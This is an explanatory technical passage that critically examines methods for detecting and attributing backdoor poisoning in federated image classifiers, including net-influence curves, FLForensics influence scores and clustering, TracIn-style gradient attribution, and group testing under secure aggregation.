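| | Moved to lower the loss | Moved to raise the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 weights for "sneaker" | $S_1$ | $S_3$ |
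| Top 100 weights for "sandal" | $S_2$ | $S_4$ |

The losses in the upper and lower rows are measured against "sneaker" and "sandal", respectively. A weight in $S_1$, for instance, matters to the backdoor and changed in a direction that favours it.

### The net-influence formula

From these sets, Ozdayi and colleagues calculate a malicious and an honest influence for the round:

$$I_{\text{adv}} = \lVert S_1 \setminus S_2 \rVert_2 - \lVert S_3 \setminus S_4 \rVert_2$$

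$$I_{\text{hon}} = \lVert S_2 \setminus S_1 \rVert_2 - \lVert S_4 \setminus S_3 \rVert_2$$

The backslash removes from the set before it anything that is also in the set after it. A weight can belong to both $S_1$ and $S_2$ if its movement made both answers more likely, perhaps by making "ankle boot" less likely. It makes sense to leave out such a weight because it favours neither side. The double bars with the subscript 2 mean the usual length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

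Net influence is $I_{\text{hon}} - I_{\text{adv}}$. A positive value means that the honest side is ahead.

Suppose that in one round the norm of $S_1 \setminus S_2$ is 5, which two weights with values of 3 and 4 would give. Let $S_3 \setminus S_4$ be empty, with a norm of 0, and let $S_2 \setminus S_1$ and $S_4 \setminus S_3$ have norms of 1 and 2. Then

$$I_{\text{adv}} = 5 - 0 = 5, \qquad I_{\text{hon}} = 1 - 2 = -1$$

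and net influence is $-1 - 5 = -6$. Honest influence is negative here because the weights that matter to "sandal" mostly moved in the wrong direction for it. The attacker gained on both counts.

Ozdayi and colleagues then add up the net influence over the rounds. If the next two rounds gave +1 and +2, the running total would rise from −6 to −5 and then −3. It would still be negative even though the honest side had won both rounds, so the slope of the curve shows which side is currently ahead and its height shows which side has been ahead overall.

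Because the lengths are square roots of sums of squares, they don't add up as the term "total influence" in the conjecture suggests. Together, twenty-five weights of 1 have a norm of 5, the same as a single weight of 5. An attack that spread its effect over many weights would therefore score lower than one that concentrated the same total in a few.

### What the curves showed

Ozdayi and colleagues plotted the running total alongside the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered inputs measured against the target label. They did this for both FedAvg and RLR, over 200 rounds on the IID sandals and 500 rounds on the non-IID digits.

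Under FedAvg, net influence quickly turned negative on both datasets while the backdoor loss fell, and the backdoor succeeded. Under RLR, net influence was positive on both, the backdoor loss rose, and the defence prevented the backdoor. All four curves therefore have the sign the conjecture predicts.

Ozdayi and colleagues themselves describe net influence as only "loosely correlated" with the backdoor loss, and they report no correlation coefficient. A loose link is about what one would expect from the formula. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately

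$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \, (w_{t+1,i} - w_{t,i})$$

taken over all the weights in the network. The net-influence formula covers at most 200 of them in any round, and combines them through norms instead of multiplying each movement by its gradient. The lists can also change after every round, so the running total adds up figures for different weights.

Four curves from two datasets are not much evidence. Without the defence, the attack succeeded almost completely in both experiments. A more demanding test would have included attacks that only half worked, to see whether net influence was then close to zero.

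### What the formula leaves open

Ozdayi and colleagues define $S_1$ to $S_4$ as sets of weights, but a set has no length until each member is given a number, and they don't specify in their appendix which number to use. The distance each weight moved in the round seems the most natural choice, but it could also be the weight's Fisher value or the weight itself.

This choice can reverse the result. Suppose $S_1 \setminus S_2$ contains two weights that moved by 3 and 4 and each have a Fisher value of 1, while $S_2 \setminus S_1$ contains one weight that moved by 1 and has a Fisher value of 6. The other two sets are empty. Net influence is $1 - 5 = -4$ when measured by movement, so malicious influence is greater, but about $6 - 1.4 = +4.6$ when measured by Fisher value, so honest influence is greater.

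It is also unclear what $S_3$ and $S_4$ contain under plain FedAvg. The appendix attributes the split between weights that lower the loss and weights that raise it to RLR, which reverses some steps, but FedAvg reverses none. Under FedAvg, $S_3$ and $S_4$ either are empty or contain every weight that moved in a direction that raised the relevant loss, whatever the reason.

It may seem a technicality, but a short calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose the model gives a trojaned sandal the label "sneaker" with probability $p$ and "sandal" with probability $1 - p$, and nothing to any other class. Let $u$ be the score for "sneaker" minus the score for "sandal". Then

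$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_i} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log (1-p)}{\partial w_i} = -p\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial w_i}$$

For a single input, the Fisher values for the two labels are the squares of these derivatives, so they differ only by a factor that is the same for every weight. Both labels therefore produce the same top 100 weights. The derivatives have opposite signs, so any change in the weights that lowers the loss for "sneaker" raises it for "sandal".

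If the sets record the direction in which each weight moved, $S_1$ is identical to $S_4$ and $S_2$ to $S_3$. With the norms taken over movement, honest influence equals malicious influence with the sign changed, and net influence is twice the honest figure. Honest and malicious influence therefore measure the same movement along the line between "sandal" and "sneaker".

If $S_3$ and $S_4$ instead contain only the weights on which RLR reversed the step, the same calculation gives a net influence of exactly zero in every round under FedAvg, because all 100 weights go into both $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the subtraction removes them. Any curve above or below zero would have to come from weights that are in only one of those two sets.

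The real lists surely differed somewhat. Both datasets have ten classes, so the model usually gives some probability to other labels, and $p$ varies between triggered inputs. Still, the weights that the two lists share are counted twice under one interpretation and not at all under the other.

The reported curves make it unlikely both that $S_3$ and $S_4$ were empty under FedAvg and that the norms used Fisher values. Once a backdoor works, $p$ is close to 1, so the Fisher values for "sneaker" are tiny and those for "sandal" are large. With this combination, honest influence would be larger in every round after the attack had succeeded, and the running total would tend to climb. That is hard to reconcile with the negative net influence that Ozdayi and colleagues report. The results fit best if the sets record direction and the norms record movement, although the calculation for two classes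 then suggests that honest and malicious influence are nearly the same measurement.

### Whose influence is it?

A more basic problem is that the procedure, as Ozdayi and colleagues describe it, never uses an individual client's update. It needs the global model after each round, the triggered inputs with their two labels, and the direction in which the server moved each weight. "Honest influence" here means movement towards the honest answer, regardless of which clients caused it.

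The same influence can easily be honest in one sense and malicious in the other. The formula would count the honest sneaker shop's push towards "sneaker" as malicious influence. A malicious client that also trains on ordinary sandals may push some weights towards "sandal", and the formula would count this as honest influence.

Under RLR, the server also affects how the weights move, in addition to the honest and malicious clients. In the first row of the table of invented rounds, the honest clients contributed −0.002 to the average and the malicious client contributed +0.030. RLR reversed the result, so the weight fell by 0.028, towards "sandal". Under the formula, this would count as a gain for the honest side. But reversing the honest clients' contribution moved the weight 0.002 towards "sneaker", so the whole gain came from reversing the malicious update.

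Ozdayi and colleagues could have added up the honest and malicious clients' shares separately and compared each total with the gradient on triggered inputs. This is possible in a simulation because the experimenter knows which clients are malicious, and the FedAvg step on each weight is the sum of the clients' shares. Under FedAvg, this would have tested the conjecture much more directly. Under RLR, they would also have had to decide whether to attribute a reversed share to the client that sent it or to the server that reversed it.

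## How can a server score each client's part in a triggered prediction?

The net-influence formula measures changes in the global model, so it can't show which clients caused them. FLForensics, a method by Jia and colleagues, instead uses the clients' own updates to divide the fall in loss on one triggered input among the clients. The calculation doesn't require knowing in advance which clients are malicious, so a real server could do it.

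### Splitting up the fall in loss

Suppose a user reports a trojaned sandal that the finished model labels "sneaker". Let $\ell(x, y; w)$ be the loss of a model with weights $w$ on that picture $x$, measured against the label $y$, "sneaker". Over $R$ rounds of training, this loss fell from its value at $w_0$ to its value at $w_R$. The total fall is the sum of the changes in the individual rounds, because all the intermediate losses cancel:

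$$\ell(x, y; w_0) - \ell(x, y; w_R) = \sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \big[\ell(x, y; w_t) - \ell(x, y; w_{t+1})\big]$$

This equation is exact, and a server that kept every global model could compute each term. But it divides the fall among rounds, and the investigator wants to divide it among clients.

The small-step approximation from the previous section helps here. With $\nabla \ell$ for the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, it gives

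$$\ell(x, y; w_t) - \ell(x, y; w_{t+1}) \approx -\nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

This approximation is called first-order because it ignores how the slope of the loss changes along the way.

The movement $w_{t+1} - w_t$ combines the updates of all the clients in the round. To isolate client $i$, Jia and colleagues replace it with the movement that the server would have made with that client's update alone. They write $g_t^{(i)}$ for the update and $\alpha_t$ for the server's step size, which the earlier formula for FedAvg called $\Delta$ and $\eta$. Adding up the rounds in which the server selected the client gives its influence score:

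$$s_i = -\sum_{t \,:\, i \in S_t} \alpha_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

### Two clients and two rounds

In an invented example, a model has only two weights and is trained for two rounds with a step size of 1. On the trojaned sandal, the gradient of the loss is (−2, 1) in round 1 and (−1, 0.5) in round 2, so raising the first weight makes "sneaker" more likely and raising the second makes it less likely. Each client sends its own update, unchanged, in both rounds.

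| Update | Round 1 | Round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The first entry, for example, is −[(−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0)] = 1.

A positive score means that the client's updates lowered the loss for "sneaker", pushing the model towards the backdoor's answer, and a negative score means that they pushed it away. A score of zero can mean that the client did nothing or that its effects cancelled, as they would for a client that sent (0.5, 1) both times. The honest sneaker shop from the earlier example would also have a positive score, so Jia and colleagues add a second score based on an input without the trigger.

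The same update scored half as much in round 2 because the gradient was half as long. Gradients tend to shrink in real training too, because the loss flattens once the model assigns a high probability to its answer. Clients that took part while the backdoor was forming therefore tend to score higher. A malicious client that joined later and only maintained the backdoor could have a score near zero.

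### Earlier scores for training examples

The score adapts an idea from research on finding which training examples led to a prediction, in models trained in one place. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed one such method, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Its ideal form assumes that training uses one example at a time. Each example gets credit for the fall in the test input's loss at the steps that used it, so the credits add up exactly to the total fall.

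Practical training uses a batch of examples at each step. Garima and colleagues see no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples in a batch, so they use the first-order approximation. Each example in a batch of $b$ then gets $1/b$ of the product of the step size, its own gradient and the test input's gradient. A round of federated learning poses the same problem, with clients in place of examples.

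The link is closest when a client takes a single gradient step of size $\beta$ on all its data. Its update is then $-\beta \nabla L_i$, where $L_i$ is the client's own average loss, and its score for the round becomes

$$\alpha_t \beta \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \nabla L_i(w_t)$$

This score is TracIn's dot product of gradients, with the client's whole dataset in place of one training example. Clients usually take several gradient steps before sending an update, but the update is the sum of those steps, so the server doesn't need the client's data or the gradient from each step.

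To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% for two other methods. The result is encouraging for gradient-based scores, although finding mislabelled images is easier than tracing one prediction back to its causes.

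TracIn's more serious weakness for backdoors is that it ranks examples the model already predicts confidently as unimportant, even if the model's behaviour depends on them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, point out that this happens because such examples have very small gradients. They trained a model to tell frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros, with 150 zeros among more than 10,000 pictures. TracIn and similar methods failed to rank the training zeros highly as influences on the model's answer for a new zero.

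The gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) score ignores the lengths of the two gradients by using the cosine of the angle between them instead of their dot product. Corrections of this kind improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times.

According to Rose and colleagues, Poison Forensics (Shan and colleagues, 2022) groups the training examples by their gradients and approximately removes the effect of one group at a time from the model. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the method rules out that group and continues with the rest. All three methods were designed for an investigator who has the training data, which a federated server doesn't have.

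### Why the scores don't add up to the fall in loss

In the example with two weights, suppose the server uses FedAvg and the clients hold equal amounts of data. In each round, the server moves the model by the average of the two updates, (0.2, 0.1). To first order, the loss falls by 0.3 and then by 0.15, a total of 0.45. The scores add up to 0.9, twice that total, because the formula calculates each client's score as if that client's update alone had moved the model.

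Halving the scores gives 0.75 and −0.3, which do add up to 0.45. A constant factor like this doesn't change the ranking of clients. But the factor isn't constant if the number of participants changes between rounds, or if FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data. Under FedAvg, the server could correct for both by using the weights it applied.

Curvature causes a harder problem. Suppose the trojaned sandal has only two possible labels, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the margin for "sneaker". At $u = -4$, the loss is 4.02. If a malicious client scales up its update and raises the margin by 10 in one step, the loss falls almost to zero. The first-order estimate of that fall is 9.82, more than double the original loss.

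Now suppose an honest step lowers the margin by 10 and removes the backdoor completely. The loss rises back to 4.02, but the slope at $u = 6$ is so shallow that the first-order estimate of the rise is only about 0.02, so the honest client gets almost no credit for undoing the attack. The estimates for the two steps add up to 9.8, although the loss ended where it started.

Smaller steps give much better estimates. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared the first-order estimate with the actual change in loss at each step and found a correlation of 0.978. A federated round usually changes the model more than one such step does. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jia and colleagues, 100 clients shared 50,000 images and trained on batches of 64, so an average client took about eight steps per round. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the loss is linear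 around each global model, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. They tested whether the scores could be used to identify the malicious clients, so their results don't show how closely the scores follow the loss.

### Servers that don't average

Many defences replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. Under such a rule, the scores wouldn't add up even if the loss were linear. Suppose the server takes the median update for each weight, and three clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for one weight. That weight moves by 0.2. The formula treats the third client as if it had moved the weight by 0.9, but that client could have sent 0.3 without changing the result. The median isn't a sum of the clients' contributions, so there is no natural way to divide it among them.

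The gap is larger when the server discards a suspicious update altogether, because the formula still scores that update. Under the robust learning rate, the score can have the wrong sign. If a malicious client tries to push a weight up and the server reverses the step, the weight falls, but the client's score still reflects an increase.

In these cases, the score measures how much a client tried to influence the prediction. An investigator looking for attackers may want that, but it is a misleading account of how the model produced its answer.

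Jia and colleagues tested the method with four robust rules on CIFAR-10. It identified every malicious client under all four, but under one it also wrongly flagged three of the 80 honest clients. The attack still had an ASR of 64% to 95% under these rules, so the defences had largely failed, and the test provides little evidence about scores under a defence that works.

### What happens when every update has the same length

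In their experiments, Jia and colleagues also scale every update to a length of 1 before computing the score, so that clients and rounds with unusually long updates don't dominate. In the example with two weights, this changes the scores from 1.5 and −0.6 to 3.0 and about −2.7. The client that pushed towards "sneaker" had two and a half times as much influence as the other before scaling, but their influence is nearly equal in size afterwards because only the directions of their updates count.

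This makes the score useless as a share of the loss, but it has advantages for detection. An attacker can't lower its score by sending a shorter update in the same direction, or raise it by multiplying the update by ten, even though the larger update would do far more damage to the model. Jia and colleagues varied the attackers' scaling factor from 0.5 to 40 and identified every client correctly each time, partly because scaling the scores cancels the attackers' factor out of their own updates.

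There are two opposite reasons to control for gradient length. Hammoudeh and Lowd worry that important examples can score too low because their gradients are short, whereas *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that some outliers have very long gradients, which exaggerate their influence. FLForensics controls for length only partly. It keeps the length of the triggered input's gradient, so rounds in which the model was still learning the backdoor count for more. GAS removes that length too.

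### Checkpoints and storage

To compute the score, the server needs:

- the misclassified input and the label that the model gave it
- the global model and step size from each round that it scores
- every participating client's update from those rounds, with a record of who sent it

The server doesn't need the trigger or any client's data to compute the scores. The computation is light because it takes only one gradient per stored round and one dot product per stored update.

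Storage is the main burden on the server. It can't compute the scores during training and then discard the updates, because the gradient depends on an input that nobody has reported yet. Jia and colleagues therefore save only every tenth round by default and leave the others out of the sum. On CIFAR-10, 150 checkpoints with 100 clients took up 15.22 GB, or about 1 MB per update. Keeping all 1,500 rounds would have taken about 150 GB.

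The storage needed grows with the number of weights, checkpoints and participating clients. At four bytes per weight, each update to a model with a billion weights would take 4 GB, so the same 15,000 updates would take 60 TB. Jia and colleagues report only 22.20 GB for their largest network, a ResNet-50, with 100 checkpoints and 40 clients. A standard ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights, so 4,000 full updates should take about 400 GB. They may have used a smaller version or stored less than the full updates.

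Rose and colleagues reduce the storage their tracing method needs by keeping only the final layer's gradients or by compressing gradients with random projections. A random projection turns a long list of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving the dot products between lists. The same compression could work for client updates, because the server can apply it before knowing which input it will have to investigate.

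The number of checkpoints had surprisingly little effect on the CIFAR-10 results:

| Checkpoints | Clients classified correctly | Honest clients accused | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With ten checkpoints, the server would need only about 1 GB and would wrongly flag three honest clients out of 80. But the test was easy because all 100 clients took part in every round and the malicious ones always attacked, so any checkpoint would include an attack from every malicious client.

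If the server selected a random 10% of clients in each round, a client would have a 35% chance of appearing in none of the ten checkpoints, in which case the server would have no score for it. Jia and colleagues tested such partial participation with excellent results, but they stored every round for that experiment.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. Jia and colleagues tested attacks in every second, fifth and tenth round, with a checkpoint every ten rounds. Because all three intervals divide evenly into ten, every checkpoint coincided with an attack if the two schedules started together. An attacker that knew the checkpoint schedule could behave honestly whenever the server stored its update.

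Their test with random timing is more informative. When each malicious client attacked in half of the rounds on average, the method missed 10% of them, and the attack success rate fell from 68.2% to 54.5%. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, the method missed 35%, and the success rate fell to 20.0%. A server could make evasion harder by choosing its checkpoints at random after the updates have arrived.

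Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than evenly spaced ones. A federated server can't easily use this finding to save storage, because the relevant loss is on the triggered input. The loss on ordinary data may already be flat when an attacker plants a backdoor late in training.

Stored updates also create a privacy risk, since someone who obtains them may infer parts of the clients' data. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the server, but they acknowledge that an intruder who broke in after training would find updates that an ordinary server would have deleted.

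### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual client updates that the server needs for scoring. In a simple version, pairs of clients agree on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the two clients in the example agree on 7 for the first weight. They send 7.5 and −7.1 instead of 0.5 and −0.1. Neither number alone reveals the client's update, but the sum is still 0.4, which is all the server needs for FedAvg.

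The server can still compute a score for the whole group. Without unit-length scaling, the score is linear in the updates, so the score of a sum equals the sum of the scores. The total update is (0.4, 0.2) in each round, and the server scores it 0.6 in the first round and 0.3 in the second. These add up to 0.9, the same total as the two clients' scores of 1.5 and −0.6. But the server can't tell whether one client pushed hard for "sneaker" while the other resisted, or both pushed gently. It also can't scale each update to unit length, because it doesn't know the individual lengths.

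One compromise is to reveal sums over smaller groups. *SAFELearning* (2021) randomly assigns clients to subgroups arranged in a tree, and the server examines each subgroup's combined model for signs of poisoning. The server can leave out a suspicious subgroup, but Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) observe in *FedGT* that it can't identify the malicious clients within that subgroup.

FedGT identifies malicious clients by putting clients in overlapping groups. The idea comes from medical testing, where a laboratory can pool blood samples to run fewer tests. Suppose exactly one client is malicious, and clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group while clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If both groups test positive, the malicious client must be client 2. If only the first group tests positive, it could be client 1 or 4, and the server needs more groups to decide.

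In the main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues divided 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four. The server tested each group's combined model on 100 labelled images of its own. It clustered the groups by these results and a summary of the models' final-layer weights, then treated the best-performing cluster as clean and all other groups as contaminated. A decoding algorithm borrowed from error-correcting codes, which allows for some wrong test results, estimated which clients were malicious. The server removed those clients and continued training.

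The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where the malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. "Perfect removal" means the server knew which clients were malicious. All figures are percentages.

| Malicious clients | Horses classified as deer: no defence | FedGT | Perfect removal | Overall accuracy: no defence | FedGT | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
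| 3 | 17.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

FedGT stopped most of the attack, but with five malicious clients it left the model 4 points less accurate than perfect removal did, probably because it also removed honest clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues separately report the decoder's error rates for different levels of test error. Their figures imply that if 5% of the group tests are wrong, the decoder misclassifies about two of 15 clients when three are malicious, and four or five when five are malicious. Those error rates may be acceptable for protecting a model, but they make the decoder's output weak evidence for accusing a client.

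Non-IID data make false accusations more likely. On images of skin lesions from different medical sources, almost 20% of the group tests were wrong. With five malicious clients, FedGT reduced the attack's success more than removing exactly those five did, because it also excluded honest clients whose unusual data biased the model towards the attacker's label. Average accuracy across lesion types fell to 54.9%, compared with 61.0% when only the malicious clients were removed.

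The loss of privacy is easier to calculate. Overlapping groups can reveal more than their size suggests. For instance, if the server knows the sum for clients A, B and C and the sum for A and B, it can subtract to get C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose groups for which no such combination isolates fewer than four clients. This gives clients the same protection as secure aggregation among four participants, instead of 15. The testing round also needs about twice as much communication as an ordinary round, although a single testing round was enough in these experiments. With 30 clients in 12 groups of six, the protection rises to that of six participants, and FedGT still came close to perfect removal when six clients were malicious.

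These attacks had no trigger, so the server could detect them from mistakes on ordinary pictures of horses. This test would probably miss a triggered backdoor, because ordinary accuracy barely changed in the sandal experiment. A server that had stored the groups' sums could wait for a triggered input and then compute a gradient score for each group. Eight group scores are not enough to determine 15 client scores, so the server would still need an assumption to identify the attackers, such as that only a few clients have large positive scores.

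*SMTFL* (2025) evaluates clients in groups and changes the groups over time. The server checks how a group's combined gradient affects the global model's performance and gives every member the same evaluation. An honest client may therefore get a bad evaluation because a malicious client is in its group. In later rounds, the server splits that group's members among different groups, so that the malicious client keeps getting bad evaluations while the honest ones recover. This takes several rounds and works best if the attacker keeps attacking.

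Cryptography can also hide the scoring itself. In Rose and colleagues' method, the servers work on encrypted shares of the owners' data. They compare the gradient of the misclassified input with gradients from each owner's examples, combine the most relevant results into one score per owner, and reveal only the ranking and the list of accused owners. This keeps individual gradients hidden, but the owners have to hand over their datasets in encrypted form, whereas in federated learning the data never leave the client.

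Even a ranking of clients reveals something about their data. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, inferred the relative quality of participants' datasets in image-recognition experiments, although secure aggregation hid the individual updates. They used the results to detect misbehaviour, but a curious server could also use them to learn, for example, which hospital has the worst data.

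## How can a malicious client be told from an honest one with a high score?

Honest clients such as the sneaker shop can have high influence scores too. When Jia and colleagues used only the influence score on CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients and 80 honest ones, they caught every attacker but also accused ten honest clients, so a third of the accusations were false. If only three of the 100 clients had been malicious and the same share of honest clients had been accused, about 12 of the 15 accused clients would have been innocent.

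The honest clients most at risk of being mistaken for malicious ones are those with many examples of the target label. Jia and colleagues call these label-rich clients "Category I" clients.

The CIFAR-10 experiment contained such clients by design. Jia and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups, one per class. Each group received half of the pictures of its own class, and the other nine groups shared the rest. A client in the target label's group therefore had about 250 pictures with that label, and any other client had about 28. The groups had ten clients on average, and there were also ten false accusations, so the method may have accused the target label's whole group.

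### A second score without the trigger

FLForensics separates label-rich clients from attackers by scoring every client again, replacing the triggered input with an input $x'$ that doesn't carry the trigger. This second score, $s'_i$, uses the same formula, target label and checkpoints as the first score, $s_i$.

The shop should score high on both inputs, because its updates favour "sneaker" whether or not there is a plus sign. A malicious client also trains on many pictures labelled "sneaker", but the plus sign lets the model tell them apart from ordinary sandals. Its updates should therefore have less effect on an input without the plus sign. Jia and colleagues expect three groups:

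| Client | Score on the triggered input | Score on the input without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | High | Low |
| Honest, label-rich | High | High |
| Other honest | Low | Low |

The second input can be a real picture of a sneaker. A server without any pictures can use random noise instead, as Jia and colleagues do by default.

### From scores to accusations

The server treats each client as a point, with the two scores as coordinates, and groups the points with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave isolated points as outliers.

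Jia and colleagues divide each of the two scores by its range before measuring the distance between clients, because the ranges can be very different. Suppose the first score runs from −5 to 45 and the second from −1 to 1. A difference of 5 on the first score is a tenth of its range, and a difference of 1 on the second is half of its range, but ordinary distance would treat the difference of 5 as much larger. In one of their experiments, clustering by ordinary distance put malicious and honest clients in the same clusters, while clustering by scaled distance separated them.

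The server then discards every cluster whose average first score isn't positive. For each remaining cluster, it divides the average second score by the average first score. A low ratio means that the clients' effect depended heavily on the trigger. The threshold is the same ratio for all the clients in the remaining clusters, $P$, taken together:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} s'_i}{\sum_{i \in P} s_i}$$

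FLForensics accuses every cluster with a ratio of $\tau$ or less. In this invented example, it gets everything right:

| Cluster | Clients | Average first score | Average second score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Honest, label-rich | 10 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Other honest | 70 | −1 | −0.2 | Discarded |

The threshold is (8 + 36) / (80 + 30) = 0.4, so the server accuses the malicious cluster and clears the label-rich one.

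This threshold is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so the lowest ratio can't be above it. FLForensics therefore accuses at least one cluster whenever any cluster has a positive average first score. If the 20 attackers in the example had trained honestly, only the label-rich cluster would remain. Its ratio and the threshold would both be 1.2, and the server would accuse all ten clients in that cluster.

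The relative threshold can also miss attackers. If no honest cluster has a positive average and the attackers form two clusters with ratios of 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold lies between them and the cluster with the ratio of 0.3 escapes detection.

The published algorithm also doesn't check that an outlier's first score is positive before the server compares the outlier's ratio with the threshold. An honest client with scores of −0.5 and 0.3 has a ratio of −0.6, which is below the threshold in the example. The server would accuse it even though its updates pushed the model away from the backdoor. Requiring a positive first score would fix this.

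Jia and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to seven, so outliers matter most when there are few attackers. Three attackers can't form their own cluster, and the method has to catch them as outliers or as part of a larger cluster. Jia and colleagues tested malicious shares of 10% and above, arguing that smaller shares don't make effective attacks. However, in the simulation by Zeng and colleagues described earlier, three attackers among 100 clients achieved an ASR of about 94%.

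### What the theorems prove

Jia and colleagues support the method with theorems that rest on a formal definition of an attack. At every checkpoint, the definition compares what would happen if the server applied only the update of a malicious client $i$ or only that of an honest client $j$. The malicious update must leave the loss on the triggered input at least as low:

$$\ell(x, y; w_t + g_t^{(i)}) \le \ell(x, y; w_t + g_t^{(j)})$$

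On the input without the trigger, the honest update must leave the loss at least as low. Jia and colleagues also assume that the loss is linear near each global model, which makes the first-order approximation from the previous section exact. Substituting it into the inequality cancels the loss at $w_t$ and leaves

$$\nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)} \le \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(j)}$$

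Multiplying by $-\alpha_t$ reverses the inequality, and summing over the checkpoints gives $s_i \ge s_j$. The same steps for the other input give $s'_i \le s'_j$. The gap $s'_i - s_i$ is therefore never larger for a malicious client than for an honest one, which is the main theorem.

The result is correct but adds little to the definition, because if malicious updates contribute more to the backdoor than honest ones in every stored round, they also contribute more in total. The theorems give no reason to expect real attacks to meet that condition. A separate theorem ranks label-rich clients above other honest clients on the first score, but it too assumes that their updates already rank that way.

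The definition also implies more than the experiments support. It applies to every honest client, including the label-rich ones, so the first score alone should rank every attacker at least as high as the sneaker shop. But Jia and colleagues introduced the second score because the first didn't separate attackers from label-rich honest clients in their experiments. Either the assumptions failed in those experiments, or the differences in score were too small to be useful.

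The algorithm uses ratios instead of gaps, but the argument for this switch omits a condition. Jia and colleagues state that if both clients have positive first scores, the malicious client's ratio can't be the larger one. Their proof holds only if the honest client's second score is also non-negative. For instance, scores of (2, −1) for the attacker and (1, −1) for the honest client satisfy both inequalities, but the ratios are −0.5 and −1, so the honest client looks more suspicious. A negative second score is unlikely on a real picture of a sneaker, which honest training should help the model recognise. There is less reason to expect a non-negative score on random noise.

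The theorems also assume that the second input is a real picture, but most tests used noise. The unit-length scaling described earlier can change the ranking too. A malicious update of length 10 that lowers the loss by 3 counts for 0.3 after scaling, while an honest update of length 2 that lowers it by 1 counts for 0.5. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice, so the case for the method depends on its detection results.

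### How well two scores work

Jia and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits, tweets to be classified as positive or negative, and photographs of fruit. Each federation had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except the one for fruit photographs, which had 40 clients, eight of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the malicious ones attacked each time.

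They used three attacks. In the Scaling attack, a malicious client copies its training examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the target label. The client can then enlarge its update, although the default setting left the update's length unchanged. A Little Is Enough uses the same altered data but calculates the malicious update by solving an optimisation problem. The Edge attack uses relabelled edge cases, like those of Wang and colleagues, instead of a trigger.

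The table shows the percentage of honest clients that the method accused with one score and with two.

| Dataset | Scaling | A Little Is Enough | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 11.3 → 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 10.0 → 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 12.5 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 10.0 → 0 |
| Tweets | 12.5 → 2.5 | 12.5 → 0 | 10.0 → 3.8 |
| Fruit photographs | 12.5 → 0 | 15.6 → 0 | 12.5 → 3.1 |

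With two scores, FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it accused at most three honest clients. Under the Edge attack, it missed two of the 20 attackers on CIFAR-10 and one of the eight on the fruit photographs. The one-score version caught both of the attackers that FLForensics missed on CIFAR-10, so adding the second score can cause some attackers to be missed.

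Replacing the noise with a real input made little difference. It reduced the false accusations on tweets to one client under both the Scaling and Edge attacks, but added one false accusation on CIFAR-10 under the Edge attack. Against a clean-label attack, in which the attackers alter pictures without changing their labels, the method found all the attackers but also accused five of the 80 honest clients.

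The second score also helped outside federated learning. Jia and colleagues treated individual training examples as clients in an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, where the target label was one of the common classes. Adding the second score reduced the share of clean examples wrongly flagged from 19.4% to 0.8%. This supports their explanation that abundant target-label data causes the false accusations.

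These results are strong, but Jia and colleagues tested only one misclassified input per dataset, picked at random, and the tables give no error ranges. Another trojaned sandal image given to the same model might lead to different accusations.

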